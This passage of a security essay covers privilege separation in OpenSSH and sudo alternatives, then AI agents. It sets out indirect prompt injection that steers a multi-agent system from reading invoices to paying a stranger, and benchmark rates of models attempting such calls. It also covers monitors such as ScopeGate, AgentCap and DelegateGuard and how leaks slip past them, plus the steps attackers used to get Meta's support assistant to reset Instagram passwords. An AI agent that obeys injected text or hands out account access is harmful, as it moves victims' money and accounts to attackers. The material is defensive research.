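For the two errors that only a logged-in user could exploit, "contained" means that the attacker would have had only the user's own powers. No audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found the zlib error. The Kerberos and challenge-response errors are the strongest evidence because they were found after the group had built the split, so they could not have influenced where the group placed it.

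The design has limits, most of which Provos and colleagues acknowledge. A hijacked worker can still open network connections and use up the machine's resources. Provos and colleagues also assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. The split doesn't protect against mistakes in the privileged code, such as CVE-2024-6387, which became public in July 2024. That flaw was in how `sshd` handled a login that took too long, and it could give a remote attacker root because the faulty code ran in the privileged process.

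The split slowed OpenSSH very little. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, and copying a ten-megabyte file took less than 1% longer. The monitor handles only a few short requests and bulk data never passes through it, so OpenSSH avoided the slow calls that were a problem in Hydra.

OpenSSH's developers have since taken the separation further. *Splitting sshd*, a message of May 2024, described the ultimate goal as putting all the privileged code in a completely different program file from the unprivileged code. Until then, the monitor and the worker had been two processes running the same program. *Release 9.8* moved the code that waits for new connections into a much smaller program of its own and removed the option to build the server without privilege separation. In April 2025, *release 10.0* also moved the login phase into a separate program, `sshd-auth`. An auditor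 can now tell more from the list of program files about which code a stranger can reach before logging in.

### A smaller sudo, and one without the bit

OpenBSD, a Unix system known for its attention to security, uses a much smaller replacement for sudo called `doas`. As OSnews points out, `doas` has the same basic weakness as sudo because it is still a set-user-ID program, but it has less code for an attacker to exploit.

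Sudo-rs is a new version of sudo written in Rust, a programming language that rules out most memory errors. It began in December 2022 with funding from Prossimo's *sudo and su* project, and in April 2026 it became the default in Ubuntu 26.04, a long-term release of one of the most popular Linux systems. Its developers hoped Rust would prevent the memory errors behind an estimated 30% of sudo's serious bugs, and in the first three years they had no memory errors to fix. But Rust could not have prevented the flaw that let an option apply another machine's rules, and Schoolderman reports that only one of the four official advisories for the original sudo since 2023 explicitly concerned memory safety.

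The project now puts more emphasis on leaving out features. Sudo-rs does not send email to administrators, log to remote servers, record whole sessions for replay, or read its rules from a network directory. The three most recent advisories for the original sudo did not affect sudo-rs because it lacked the features involved, which supports the view that rarely used features were a large part of sudo's risk. Administrators who depended on a missing feature can install the original on Ubuntu instead. Schoolderman warns against keeping both, since each extra program of this kind makes a machine less secure.

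Sudo-rs has also had flaws. Schoolderman lists five advisories, including several minor information leaks and a partial authentication bypass that only people with sudo rights could exploit. The project rated none as high severity. Rust's guarantees don't cover all of its code, either. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *sudo-rs 0.2.11* explains that sudo-rs has to call the system's C library, so its code contains hundreds of uses of the keyword `unsafe`, which permits operations that Rust cannot check. Reviewers can find these uses by searching for the keyword.

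sudo-rs still runs with all of root's authority and inherits its caller's execution context. Systemd's `run0`, by contrast, has no special powers itself. heise online's *Systemd alternative to sudo should make Linux more secure* reports that it arrived with systemd version 256 in 2024. `run0` sends a request to systemd's service manager, which already runs as root. If a service called polkit authorizes the request, the service manager starts the command in a new process, with an environment it has built from scratch.

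The programmer of a set-user-ID program has to find and neutralise everything dangerous in the environment it inherits, and anything missed may become a security hole. `run0` instead has to copy across whatever the command needs, so an oversight by its programmer may just stop the command from working properly. The commenter farnz, responding to LWN's *Systemd heads for a big round-number release* (2024), describes this as a trade-off, since users expect a command to behave much the same with and without root.

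By default, a command run through `run0` still receives all of root's authority. `run0` also makes searching the disk for set-user-ID programs less informative, because a machine with none could still let users become root by sending a message to a service. To find out who can do that, an auditor has to read polkit's rules and trust both polkit and the service manager, which has many other jobs.

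## Payment tools in AI agent frameworks, with and without a check on each call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in other software, such as searching a mailbox or paying an invoice. Like OpenSSH's server, it holds valuable credentials while reading text from strangers, and it splits the work between two parts. The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the runtime, holds the credentials and carries out the actions. But OpenSSH's monitor rejects requests that aren't allowed at that stage, while an agent's runtime often carries out whatever action the model writes.

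A tool call has four steps:

1. The runtime sends the model the user's request, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, and any documents or earlier results.
2. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and its arguments, such as `issue_refund` with an amount and a destination.
3. The runtime finds the tool by name and runs it with the application's credential, for example a key to the company's payment service.
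4. The runtime gives the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

The user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model may follow instructions in either. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when a stranger's text leads an agent to do something outside the user's task.

### Whose permission should the agent use?

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal condition for a confused deputy. Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) such that x may access y. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for an authenticated user and

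(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, a user who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent that does for every employee's salary. The agent answers using its own access when it should have used the user's. The condition is about as broad as the one in *Proof-of-Continuity*. An assistant that shows employees only their own payslips from the same database would also meet the condition.

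Making the agent act with the user's permissions fixes the salary case but does not stop prompt injection. A finance manager is allowed to pay invoices, so an agent with only that manager's permissions can still pay a fraudulent one if an email contains instructions to do so. Siu and colleagues treat this as a separate failure, which occurs when an instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. They require both conditions because an agent can properly follow some instructions from strangers, such as a recipe's instruction to set the oven to a certain temperature. The agent is still a confused deputy by Hardy's account, because it uses the manager's authority to serve whoever wrote the email.

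### From an invoice to a payment

Many applications divide work among several agents. The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request to read invoices can end in a payment. In its example, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents.

| Step | What happens | What the request can now cause |
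|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox | Reading the inbox |
| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message that contains a stranger's instructions | Reading the inbox |
| 3 | The instructions call for a payment | Reading the inbox |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes this on to a finance agent and leaves out the read-only limit | A payment, because the finance agent is able to make one |
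| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | The money moves |
| 6 | The payment service authenticates the caller, but cannot tell that the request came from an email | – |

Authority grew at step 4, although no program received a new permission there. The finance agent could already make payments. The read-only limit existed only in the user's wording, and the orchestrator dropped it when it wrote a new message. An auditor who looked only at credentials would find nothing wrong, because each one was valid and held by the program it was meant for. This is accidental amplification, and a check just before step 5 could have stopped it if the check had been given the user's request or the acceptable payees.

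### An audit of three frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the runtime. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The audit looked for a check on the actual argument values that runs before the tool does and blocks the call if anything is wrong. None of the three had such a check by default.

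All three do let a developer choose which tools an agent can use. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", where "capability" means a tool available to the agent, not an unforgeable reference. Exposing a refund tool lets the agent make refunds in general, but deciding whether a particular refund is allowed for the requester, given its amount and destination, requires authorizing the individual call.

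In LangChain, the runtime looks up the tool the model named, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can add callbacks, but these observe the call and cannot reliably veto it. They can also require a person to approve each call, but this is off by default. LlamaIndex likewise checks that the named tool exists and calls it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model as an ordinary result, so a model can try forbidden names without triggering an alert.

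Stripe's toolkit also limits the agent to a fixed list of actions and uses a payment key that can be restricted to certain kinds of operation. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and other values that the model supplies.

Checking the form of an argument does not help here, because a stranger's account number is as well formed as the merchant's. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by giving LangChain a tool that changes which account receives a merchant's payouts in a simulated payment system. When a fixed model output specified an attacker's account, LangChain made the change.

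The finding is about the frameworks' defaults. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service, did not examine the server that Stripe runs remotely, and does not claim that the frameworks contain a vulnerability in the usual sense. Framework maintainers cannot know which accounts belong to a merchant, so it is reasonable for them to leave the policy to the developer. But they could make the runtime block a payment tool until the developer has supplied a policy.

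In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a partly different set of frameworks. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They found no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, but the result agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's and anyone can check it against the frameworks' code.

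### What the Model Context Protocol requires of servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client in the agent's application calls them. MCP's authorization rules, last revised on 28 July 2026, build on OAuth, the system behind web pages where you approve an app's access to your account. After the user approves, an authorization server issues an access token, which the client attaches to its requests.

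Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, and its rules cover only servers that clients reach over the web. A server that communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead.

A payment server may need one token from the agent and another for the payment service behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets these requirements:

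- The server must accept only tokens that an authorization server issued for that server.
- It must not forward the client's token to another service.
- If it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server.
- If it presents itself to an outside service under one fixed identity, it must get the user's consent for each new client that registers with it.

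The last rule addresses what the Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Best Practices* calls the "confused deputy problem", a much narrower failure than Hardy's. The outside service has a record that the user once approved the MCP server, so it skips its consent page the next time. A malicious client that connects through the same server can then use an approval the user gave for a different client.

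The ban on forwarding tokens is partly meant to help auditors. If a server forwarded its clients' tokens, requests could appear in the next service's logs under the wrong source, and the server might be unable to tell its own clients apart.

When each server obtains its own credential for the next hop, tokens don't leak sideways through the chain, but authority still can. Dissanayaka (2026) overstates the protection in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* by writing that authority never leaks this way. If a server's own token lets it change any merchant's payout account, an agent with a valid token can call the payout tool and name a stranger's account. The server validates the agent's token, then uses its own token with the payment service to change the account. It has followed every rule above but is still a confused deputy. Like the Tymshare compiler with its license, it holds authority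 its callers lack, so it has to decide when to use that authority for them.

The rules allow a closer check. Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:write`, and a server may look at a call's arguments to decide which scopes it needs. If the token lacks one, the server can refuse the call and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for it. But nothing requires a server to look at the arguments. Dissanayaka acknowledges that OAuth can show that a grant is valid but not that the agent should have attempted the action. Dantuluri and Sundi add that the rules do not require authority to shrink when one agent hands work to another.

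### How often models attempt a forbidden call

The missing check matters only if models write such calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports attempt rates from a companion benchmark of 27 models. Each test included untrusted text that requested an unauthorized action and presented it as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might choose for high-volume work, attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603. The mean rate for the other fifteen, all flagship models, was 0.189.

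Models within each group differed widely. Among the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini attempted the action every time. Among the flagships, gemini-3.1-pro-preview never attempted it and glm-5.2 did so 8.7% of the time, but others did so much more often. Neither mean has a confidence interval.

The wording of the untrusted text also made a large difference. In a separate set of paired tests, mistral-large attempted the action at a rate of 0.027 when the text crudely demanded it and 0.459 when the text tied it to the task, so testing only the crude version would have made the model seem nearly immune.

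These rates measure attempts, because the test environment stopped every call from having any real effect. They therefore exclude any protection from a check outside the model. They also don't measure how often attackers plant such text, or whether companies connect the cheaper models to payment tools, which Mellafe Zuvic infers from price. The paired tests used one author's scenarios, each with a single exchange, and models released since June 2026 are not included. Even a rate of zero on such a test doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker can keep trying other wordings.

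### Checking the payout account

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a short program between the model and the tools that checks each call against a policy. The policy for the payout tool approves one account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. The table shows how two calls move through the program's stages.

| Stage | Requirement | Payout to `acct_ATTACKER_999` | Payout to `acct_MERCHANT_001` |
|---|---|---|---|
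| Scope | The policy lists the tool | Passes | Passes |
| Authorization | Each restricted argument has an approved value | Denied | Passes |
| Money ceiling | A payment or refund is within its limit | Not reached | Does not apply |
| Idempotency | The application supplies a key that prevents accidental repeats, if the policy requires one | Not reached | Passes if the key is present |
| Default deny | Every earlier stage passed, with no errors | Not reached | Allowed |

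When Mellafe Zuvic sent LangChain's unauthorized payout call through ScopeGate, the program denied it at the authorization stage and the tool never ran.

There were three main sets of tests:

- **Altered calls.** ScopeGate allowed 0 of 48 unauthorized calls with disguised account names, wrong data types, misspelled tools, odd amounts or missing keys.
- **An adaptive attacker.** A model received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. ScopeGate allowed 0 of its 29 unauthorized attempts. Of the other rounds, nine produced malformed output and two produced legitimate calls.
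- **Legitimate calls.** ScopeGate wrongly refused 0 of 10.

The 48 altered calls revealed a flaw in an earlier version of ScopeGate itself. The program compared the amount with the limit to see whether it was too high. Computers have a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for the result of an invalid calculation, and any greater-than comparison with it is false. An amount of NaN was therefore never "too high", and the call passed. The current version allows an amount a only if

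a is finite and 0 ≤ a ≤ ceiling.

NaN fails this condition. The new version accepts only values confirmed to be valid, whereas the earlier one accepted any value not found to be invalid.

Ten legitimate calls are too few to judge how often the gate wrongly refuses them. A gate that refused a quarter of such calls at random would still have about a 6% chance of allowing all ten. In practice, refusals will depend on how complete the policy is. A merchant who really wants payouts to go to a new account can't arrange this through the agent alone, because somebody has to add the account to the approved set first.

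The published algorithm also does not check who made the request. It uses session information only to look for the idempotency key. If two merchants shared a policy that listed both their accounts, one merchant's agent could request payouts to the other's account, and the request would pass every stage. An operator can prevent this by loading a separate policy for each merchant, but the program doesn't require separate policies.

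### Why the policy must come from outside the model

Untrusted text can change the account number in the model's call, so ScopeGate compares that number with a set of approved accounts that the text cannot change. If the model wrote that set, or could add to it, the same text could put the attacker's account in both the call and the set, and the check would pass.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore forbids using any model output in the policy, directly or indirectly. The ban covers policies that a model drafted before the agent went into service, values that a model supplied at the start of a session, and updates fetched from anywhere the model can write to. The operator has to take the approved accounts from other records and keep them fixed for the whole conversation.

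Some working systems are less strict. Progent, an earlier tool that checks agents' calls, has the model write a policy for each task as it runs. This saves the operator work, but an attacker who can influence the model while it writes the policy can also influence the check.

### AgentCap and the source of an argument

A fixed list of approved accounts suits a merchant's payouts but not a personal assistant that pays whomever its user names. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) addresses this by checking where an argument in a tool call came from. The paper's system, AgentCap, sits between an agent and its MCP servers. For each call, the model declares a purpose from a fixed list, and a policy engine decides whether to issue a signed token. A gateway forwards the call to the tool only after checking the token.

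The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold. The right-hand column shows how they apply to `send_money` in a sample banking policy.

| Condition | For `send_money` |
|---|---|
| The system has not locked the agent out for suspicious behaviour | The same for every tool |
| The catalogue contains the tool | Listed |
| Protected arguments have support from a trusted source | The recipient |
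| The policy allows the declared purpose | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | At least 0.8 |
| The agent already holds any prerequisite tokens | One for checking the balance |
| The new token would not complete a forbidden combination | A listed group of financial operations |

The token is valid for 30 seconds and one call. The model supplies the declared purpose, so a hijacked model can supply an acceptable one. The third condition provides most of the protection against a fraudulent recipient.

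A payment can go ahead if the user's request names the recipient, even if an untrusted email contains the same name, but the engine refuses it if the name appears only in the email. It would also refuse a request to "pay the attached bill" unless the policy's author had marked the bill's payee field as trusted. The sample policy protects the recipient but not the amount, so untrusted text could still change how much a genuine payee receives.

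The trust score might let an attacker who cannot steal money stop the agent from making payments. An agent starts at 0.8, each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, and each normal action closes 1% of the gap to 1. A single refusal lowers the score to 0.56, too low for `send_money`, and under the default settings the agent would then need 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated attacks. AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. In each pair of figures below, the first is for the agent alone and the second is for the same agent with AgentCap.

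| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Loss of completed tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | 5.9 points |

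On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent completed 59.64% of tasks under attack, compared with 74.88% for AgentCap. Progent's generated policies often blocked legitimate tool-call arguments that the model had not predicted.

Some of the attacks that still worked aimed only to make the agent say something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. The rest worked because the policy left an argument unprotected or did not mark a field as untrusted.

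Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the policies before the tests and did not adjust them afterwards. But they worked from the benchmarks' own descriptions of tools and tasks, which gave the policies a considerable advantage over those in ordinary use. A bank, for example, does not have a complete list of what its customers will ask for. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

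AgentCap includes a program that examines a policy before anyone uses it. It lists which permissions an agent could hold at once and looks for combinations that would let the agent read private data and send it out. In a customer-service policy, the program found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the rules for the deletion tool contradicted each other.

When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's token must be for the same action and resource as the first. It cannot allow more calls or last longer than the first token, and each delegation must reduce the number of further levels of delegation allowed. In the invoice example, an orchestrator whose only token was for reading the inbox could not have given the finance agent a token to pay. But the finance agent could still have requested one directly from the policy engine, and the condition on the recipient would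 then have had to stop the payment.

### DelegateGuard and what it cannot prevent

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's task instead of the individual call. A trusted program, the adapter, turns the task into a grant that specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the operations it allows, where the data may go, and how many further levels of delegation it permits. A monitor outside the model then checks every attempt to move data.

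In one example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator hands the formatting to a second agent. The second agent's grant lets it transform the text and send it to the user. If text hidden in the contract leads that agent to try to send clauses to an outside address, the monitor blocks the attempt because the address is not among the permitted destinations.

Write L for the kinds of data in a grant, O for the operations, S for the destinations and d for the number of further levels of delegation it allows. A parent can create a child grant only if

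L(child) ⊆ L(parent), O(child) ⊆ O(parent), S(child) ⊆ S(parent) and d(child) < d(parent),

and only if the child's purpose falls within the parent's. Revoking a grant also disables every grant that descends from it, so an agent that wakes up after the user has cancelled the task can do nothing.

DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks in the basic test, which covered five office workflows. Each attack was designed to break one of the program's rules, so this shows little more than that the program follows its specification. Two small open models given the same attacks attempted the forbidden action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, which is more informative. In longer runs, where agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it.

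All nine leaks were in code review, where the agent's job is to post comments that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this kind could have prevented such leaks. Suppose a monitor decides by looking at who is acting, the purpose, the operation, the declared kind of data, the destination and the chain of grants, but not at what the message contains or how long it is. Suppose also that it permits some harmless message m to a destination that outsiders can read. Replace m with a secret m′ and leave everything else the same. The monitor's inputs have not changed, so

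decision(m′) = decision(m) = permit,

and the outsiders can read the secret.

The proof applies to every monitor that ignores content and quantity, however careful its policy is. It is close to the result of Rajani and colleagues about a deputy that copies an attacker's value into its own file. The same problem can arise with payments. A transfer to an approved payee usually includes a reference line, and a monitor that checks only the payee will let through any text in that line.

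The alternative is to inspect the content. One of the comparison systems did this by blocking any message that contained a known secret. It leaked nothing but also refused four of five legitimate messages, because a summary of a confidential contract is supposed to contain confidential material. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check, with content inspection for destinations that outsiders can read.

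In a set of 26 more inventive attacks, DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations each let three leaks through. In ten further cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list allowed them.

The monitor's protection depends on the adapter's first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to that grant, 30 of the 45 basic attacks succeeded, although the monitor was working correctly. The labels for kinds of data are another weak point. The systems that supply the data are meant to provide them, but in the more inventive attacks the monitor relied on labels the agent declared, so a compromised agent could leave one off.

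These systems are fast enough to check every call. AgentCap's individual steps take less than 0.2 milliseconds, and DelegateGuard's decisions take one or two microseconds. Hydra's calls were so slow that its file system checked a user's rights only when opening a file.

### Where these designs amplify authority

ScopeGate only attenuates authority. It can refuse calls the runtime would otherwise have carried out, but it cannot make new calls possible. A call that passes the check still runs with the application's whole credential.

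AgentCap and DelegateGuard attenuate authority whenever one agent delegates to another, but both also create it. AgentCap's policy engine issues a token to an agent that previously could not use the tool, and DelegateGuard's adapter issues the first grant for a task. This gives an agent less authority than holding the application's credential all day would, but for an agent that starts with nothing it is designed amplification, and the power to issue tokens or grants is the amplifier. Neither system compares what it issues with the user's own permissions in the service behind the tool, so a mistaken policy could let a user do things through the agent that the user could not do directly.

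None of the three lets a tool combine a caller's token with its own secret to gain extra rights to one particular object, the way a Hydra template or an unsealer does. The tool's extra power comes from the credential it already holds and extends to every account that credential covers. An auditor therefore has to read the policy and the code that issues tokens, and work out what each tool's credential would allow if the check in front of it failed.

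## Meta's account-recovery assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool for access to them. The tool belonged to Meta, Instagram's owner, and ran on the company's authority, like the payment tools in agent frameworks. A check that should have stopped these requests did not work for about six weeks.

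Meta had reason to make account recovery easier. NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), from state attorneys general, includes complaints from people who had lost their accounts, among them a business owner who said Meta never answered any message or form. In March 2026, Meta launched its AI support assistant worldwide, promising to resolve problems "from start to finish" and usually to respond in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords on Facebook and would do so on Instagram "in the future". But Meta had also begun offering it to people locked out of either service, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada.

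### Why recovery has to amplify authority

An owner who has lost her password can do no more with her account than a stranger can. Account recovery is meant to give her a working credential once she provides evidence that the account is hers. This is designed amplification, and the amplifier is the power to issue a password reset.

A service usually checks that someone owns an account by sending a reset link to the email address on file, since only someone who can open that mailbox can use the link. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes additional signals, such as a device the owner often uses, a familiar location, and an optional selfie video.

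Deciding whether to grant more rights was easier in Hydra and KeyKOS, because callers had to present a capability for the object first. Someone asking for account recovery presents a username, which anyone can read on Instagram, so the evidence that they own the account has to make up for the missing capability.

### How the takeovers worked

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram, a messaging service. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* fills in the later steps:

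1. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town.
2. The attacker requested a password reset and opened a chat with the support assistant.
3. The attacker gave the target's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account.
4. The assistant sent a code to the new address, and the attacker copied the code into the chat.
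5. The assistant displayed a button for resetting the password.

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes in full one request that began "Just link my new email address." The news site TechCrunch confirmed that the mailbox in the video had received a code. The code showed only that the attacker could read mail at the address they had just supplied, not that they owned the account.

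Meta's system sometimes also required a selfie. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, which cites the security blog The CyberSec Guru, attackers got past this by using AI to turn the victim's public photos into video.

Meta explained the failure in a letter of 5 June to state attorneys general. In the copy sent to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta calls the tool High Touch Support. Users could ask the tool to email them a reset link. The system should have compared the address they gave with the one on file and rejected the request if they differed, but it sent the link to whatever address the requester gave.

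In the video, the attacker first asks to link a new address, but Meta's description mentions only the reset link. The difference matters because once the new address is on file, it will pass a check against the file.

### From April to June

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, but gives no end date. The flaw may have been known earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's finding that Telegram users had been discussing it since March.

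Instructions spread widely in the last days of May. Attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also took short usernames, which they said could resell for more than half a million dollars in total.

Meta says it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. On 1 June its spokesman Andy Stone announced that the issue was resolved. According to Business Today's *Instagram sends urgent warnings to users after Meta AI hack attempts* (2026), more users had reported takeovers by 2 June. Those users may have been late to notice earlier takeovers, but Android Authority reported claims by some users that Meta had closed the front end and left the back end open. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts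 were hacked*, dates the end of the attacks to that week.

Meta also required a security check on every potentially affected account before anyone could use it, and told the owners to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### Which accounts, and how many

The figure of 20,225 people comes from Maine's listing, which puts 30 of them in Maine. Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof at login, such as a code from the owner's phone), whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Whittaker writes that Meta notified "at least" this many people, but Meta calls its count an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the resets.

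Neither Meta nor Maine specifies whether the total is for the United States or the world. Nebraska had 37 affected users, and Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population. If the two states are typical, the national figure would be closer to 7,000, which suggests that the total includes other countries. This estimate is rough at best, because the attackers chose valuable accounts, which may be concentrated in a few places.

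Reports differ on whether two-factor authentication protected accounts. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* said early on that the attack bypassed it, and *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) said that changing the email address let attackers complete the second step. Meta says attackers could log in only to accounts that had it turned off. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who released the video said the same. They had no obvious reason to understate what their method could do. On 10 June Engadget corrected its story to say that attackers had triggered resets on protected accounts without getting in.

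One report still conflicts with this. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for reverse-engineering apps, told followers that someone had hijacked a secondary account of hers that had two-factor authentication, according to Android Authority. Nobody has publicly explained that case.

If Meta is right, the second factor protected accounts because recovery only partly amplified the attacker's authority. A reset gave the attacker a new password but not the owner's phone. Meta's count excludes these protected accounts, so strangers may have reset more than 20,225 passwords.

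### Confused deputy or unchecked entrance?

Within days, SecurityWeek called the incident a classic confused deputy. The assistant had access to Meta's account systems, and when a stranger named someone else's account, it used Meta's authority on that account. At Tymshare, too, the user supplied only a name, which the program acted on with its own permission. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the attack to talking a human support worker into handing over an account. A Reuters analysis in the Miami Herald, *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), also describes attackers persuading the chatbot.

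But the attackers used hardly any persuasion. They hid no instructions in a document and did not try to override the assistant's rules. Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about prompt injection, thought the attack barely counted as an example of it. An honest owner with a new email address could have typed the same request word for word. However sceptical the model was, it could not have told the owner from an attacker by the text alone, so somebody had to check the account's records.

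Meta's letter supports a different reading. In it, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path". If so, Meta had built an amplifier with a check on it, but a second way in lacked a working check. The planned repair fits this reading because it changes the email check in what Meta calls the "Instagram recovery entry point", not the model. The claim that the back end stayed open after the chatbot was gone also fits, because it implies a route that did not need the chatbot. That claim rests on unnamed users.

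A company lawyer wrote that letter to regulators, and Meta has an interest in blaming a bug instead of a product it had just launched. "As intended" is also a weak defence if Meta intended the assistant to pass on any address without checking it. Disabling both the assistant and the code path would have been sensible whichever was at fault.

By Karp's definition, the recovery system as a whole was a confused deputy, whichever part of it should have compared the addresses. The readings are compatible on that point but differ on where the fault was. The evidence favours the second reading, mainly because the attackers needed no trick that a more careful model could have caught.

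Meta has not explained what the separate path was for, whether it was older than the assistant, which other programs could use it, or whether the model chose it or simply passed the address along. Those details would settle the question. The path may have been written for callers that had already checked the address, and become dangerous only when Meta connected the assistant to it. The Tymshare compiler's output code went wrong in this way when Hardy's group added the license. Alternatively, the path may have had its own check that was broken, which would be an ordinary programming error.

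### Recovery as a Hydra-style template

A Hydra template requires the caller to have certain rights already. A locked-out owner has none to show, so a recovery template would ask for evidence instead:

| Field | Account recovery |
|---|---|
| Object type | An Instagram account |
| Required evidence | Control of an email address that was on file for this account before the request |
| New right | To set a new password for this account, once |

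Write F(a) for the set of addresses on file for account a before the request. The system may send a reset link for a to address e only if

e ∈ F(a).

Using the link then completes the test, because it requires access to the mailbox. In the attacks Meta describes, e was outside F(a) and the system sent the link anyway.

This template would have stopped those attacks only if every password reset had to go through it. In Hydra the kernel made the comparison, so a programmer could not forget to include it. For the same protection, Meta would have to remove the power to reset passwords from the assistant and every other support program, and give it only to one component that applies the template. A written rule would not have been enough, since Meta evidently already meant to compare the addresses.

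Several other failures could survive even that arrangement:

| What goes wrong | Does the template prevent a takeover? |
|---|---|
| The assistant believes a false story and requests a reset to a stranger's address | Yes |
| Another program keeps its own power to reset passwords | No, because that program never uses the template |
| The author asks for control of any address the requester supplies | No, although a reviewer could spot the mistake in one line |
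| The attacker links a new address first and requests the reset later | No, because the address is on file by then |
| The attacker has broken into the owner's mailbox | No, because the evidence is genuine |

The fourth row may be close to what the video shows. Linking an address needs its own template, with evidence at least as strong as a reset requires, because anyone who can add an address can then recover the account. Meta's undated product page *Customer support* lists changing contact information among the assistant's functions, on Facebook first and later on Instagram.

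The template would also reject legitimate owners who have lost access to their old mailbox, because they have to give an address that is not on file, just as the attackers did. Meta could accept a selfie video instead, but attackers reportedly forged those, and a VPN was enough to imitate an owner's location. It would be safer to email the old address and wait a few days before granting the reset, so that an owner who still reads mail there could object. SecurityWeek reports that some victims said they were never notified of the reset. Hydra's template has no field for a delay or a warning, because its kernel did not need to determine who the caller was.

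## Which properties make an amplification auditable

An amplification is auditable when a person can read a limited amount of code and a list of holders and find out who can cause it and what it can do. The mint can be checked this way by reading its sixteen lines. Meta's recovery system apparently could not, since a failed comparison between two email addresses went unnoticed for about six weeks. Eight properties explain most of the difference between the cases.

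| Property | Tymshare compiler | Hydra templates | KeyKOS brands | Sealed mint | Sudo | Agent payment tools | Meta recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct amplifier with a list of holders | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unknown |
| No second path around it | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| It acts only on objects the caller passed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
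| The caller must contribute a right or evidence | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| The gain is narrow and ends with the call | No | Mostly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
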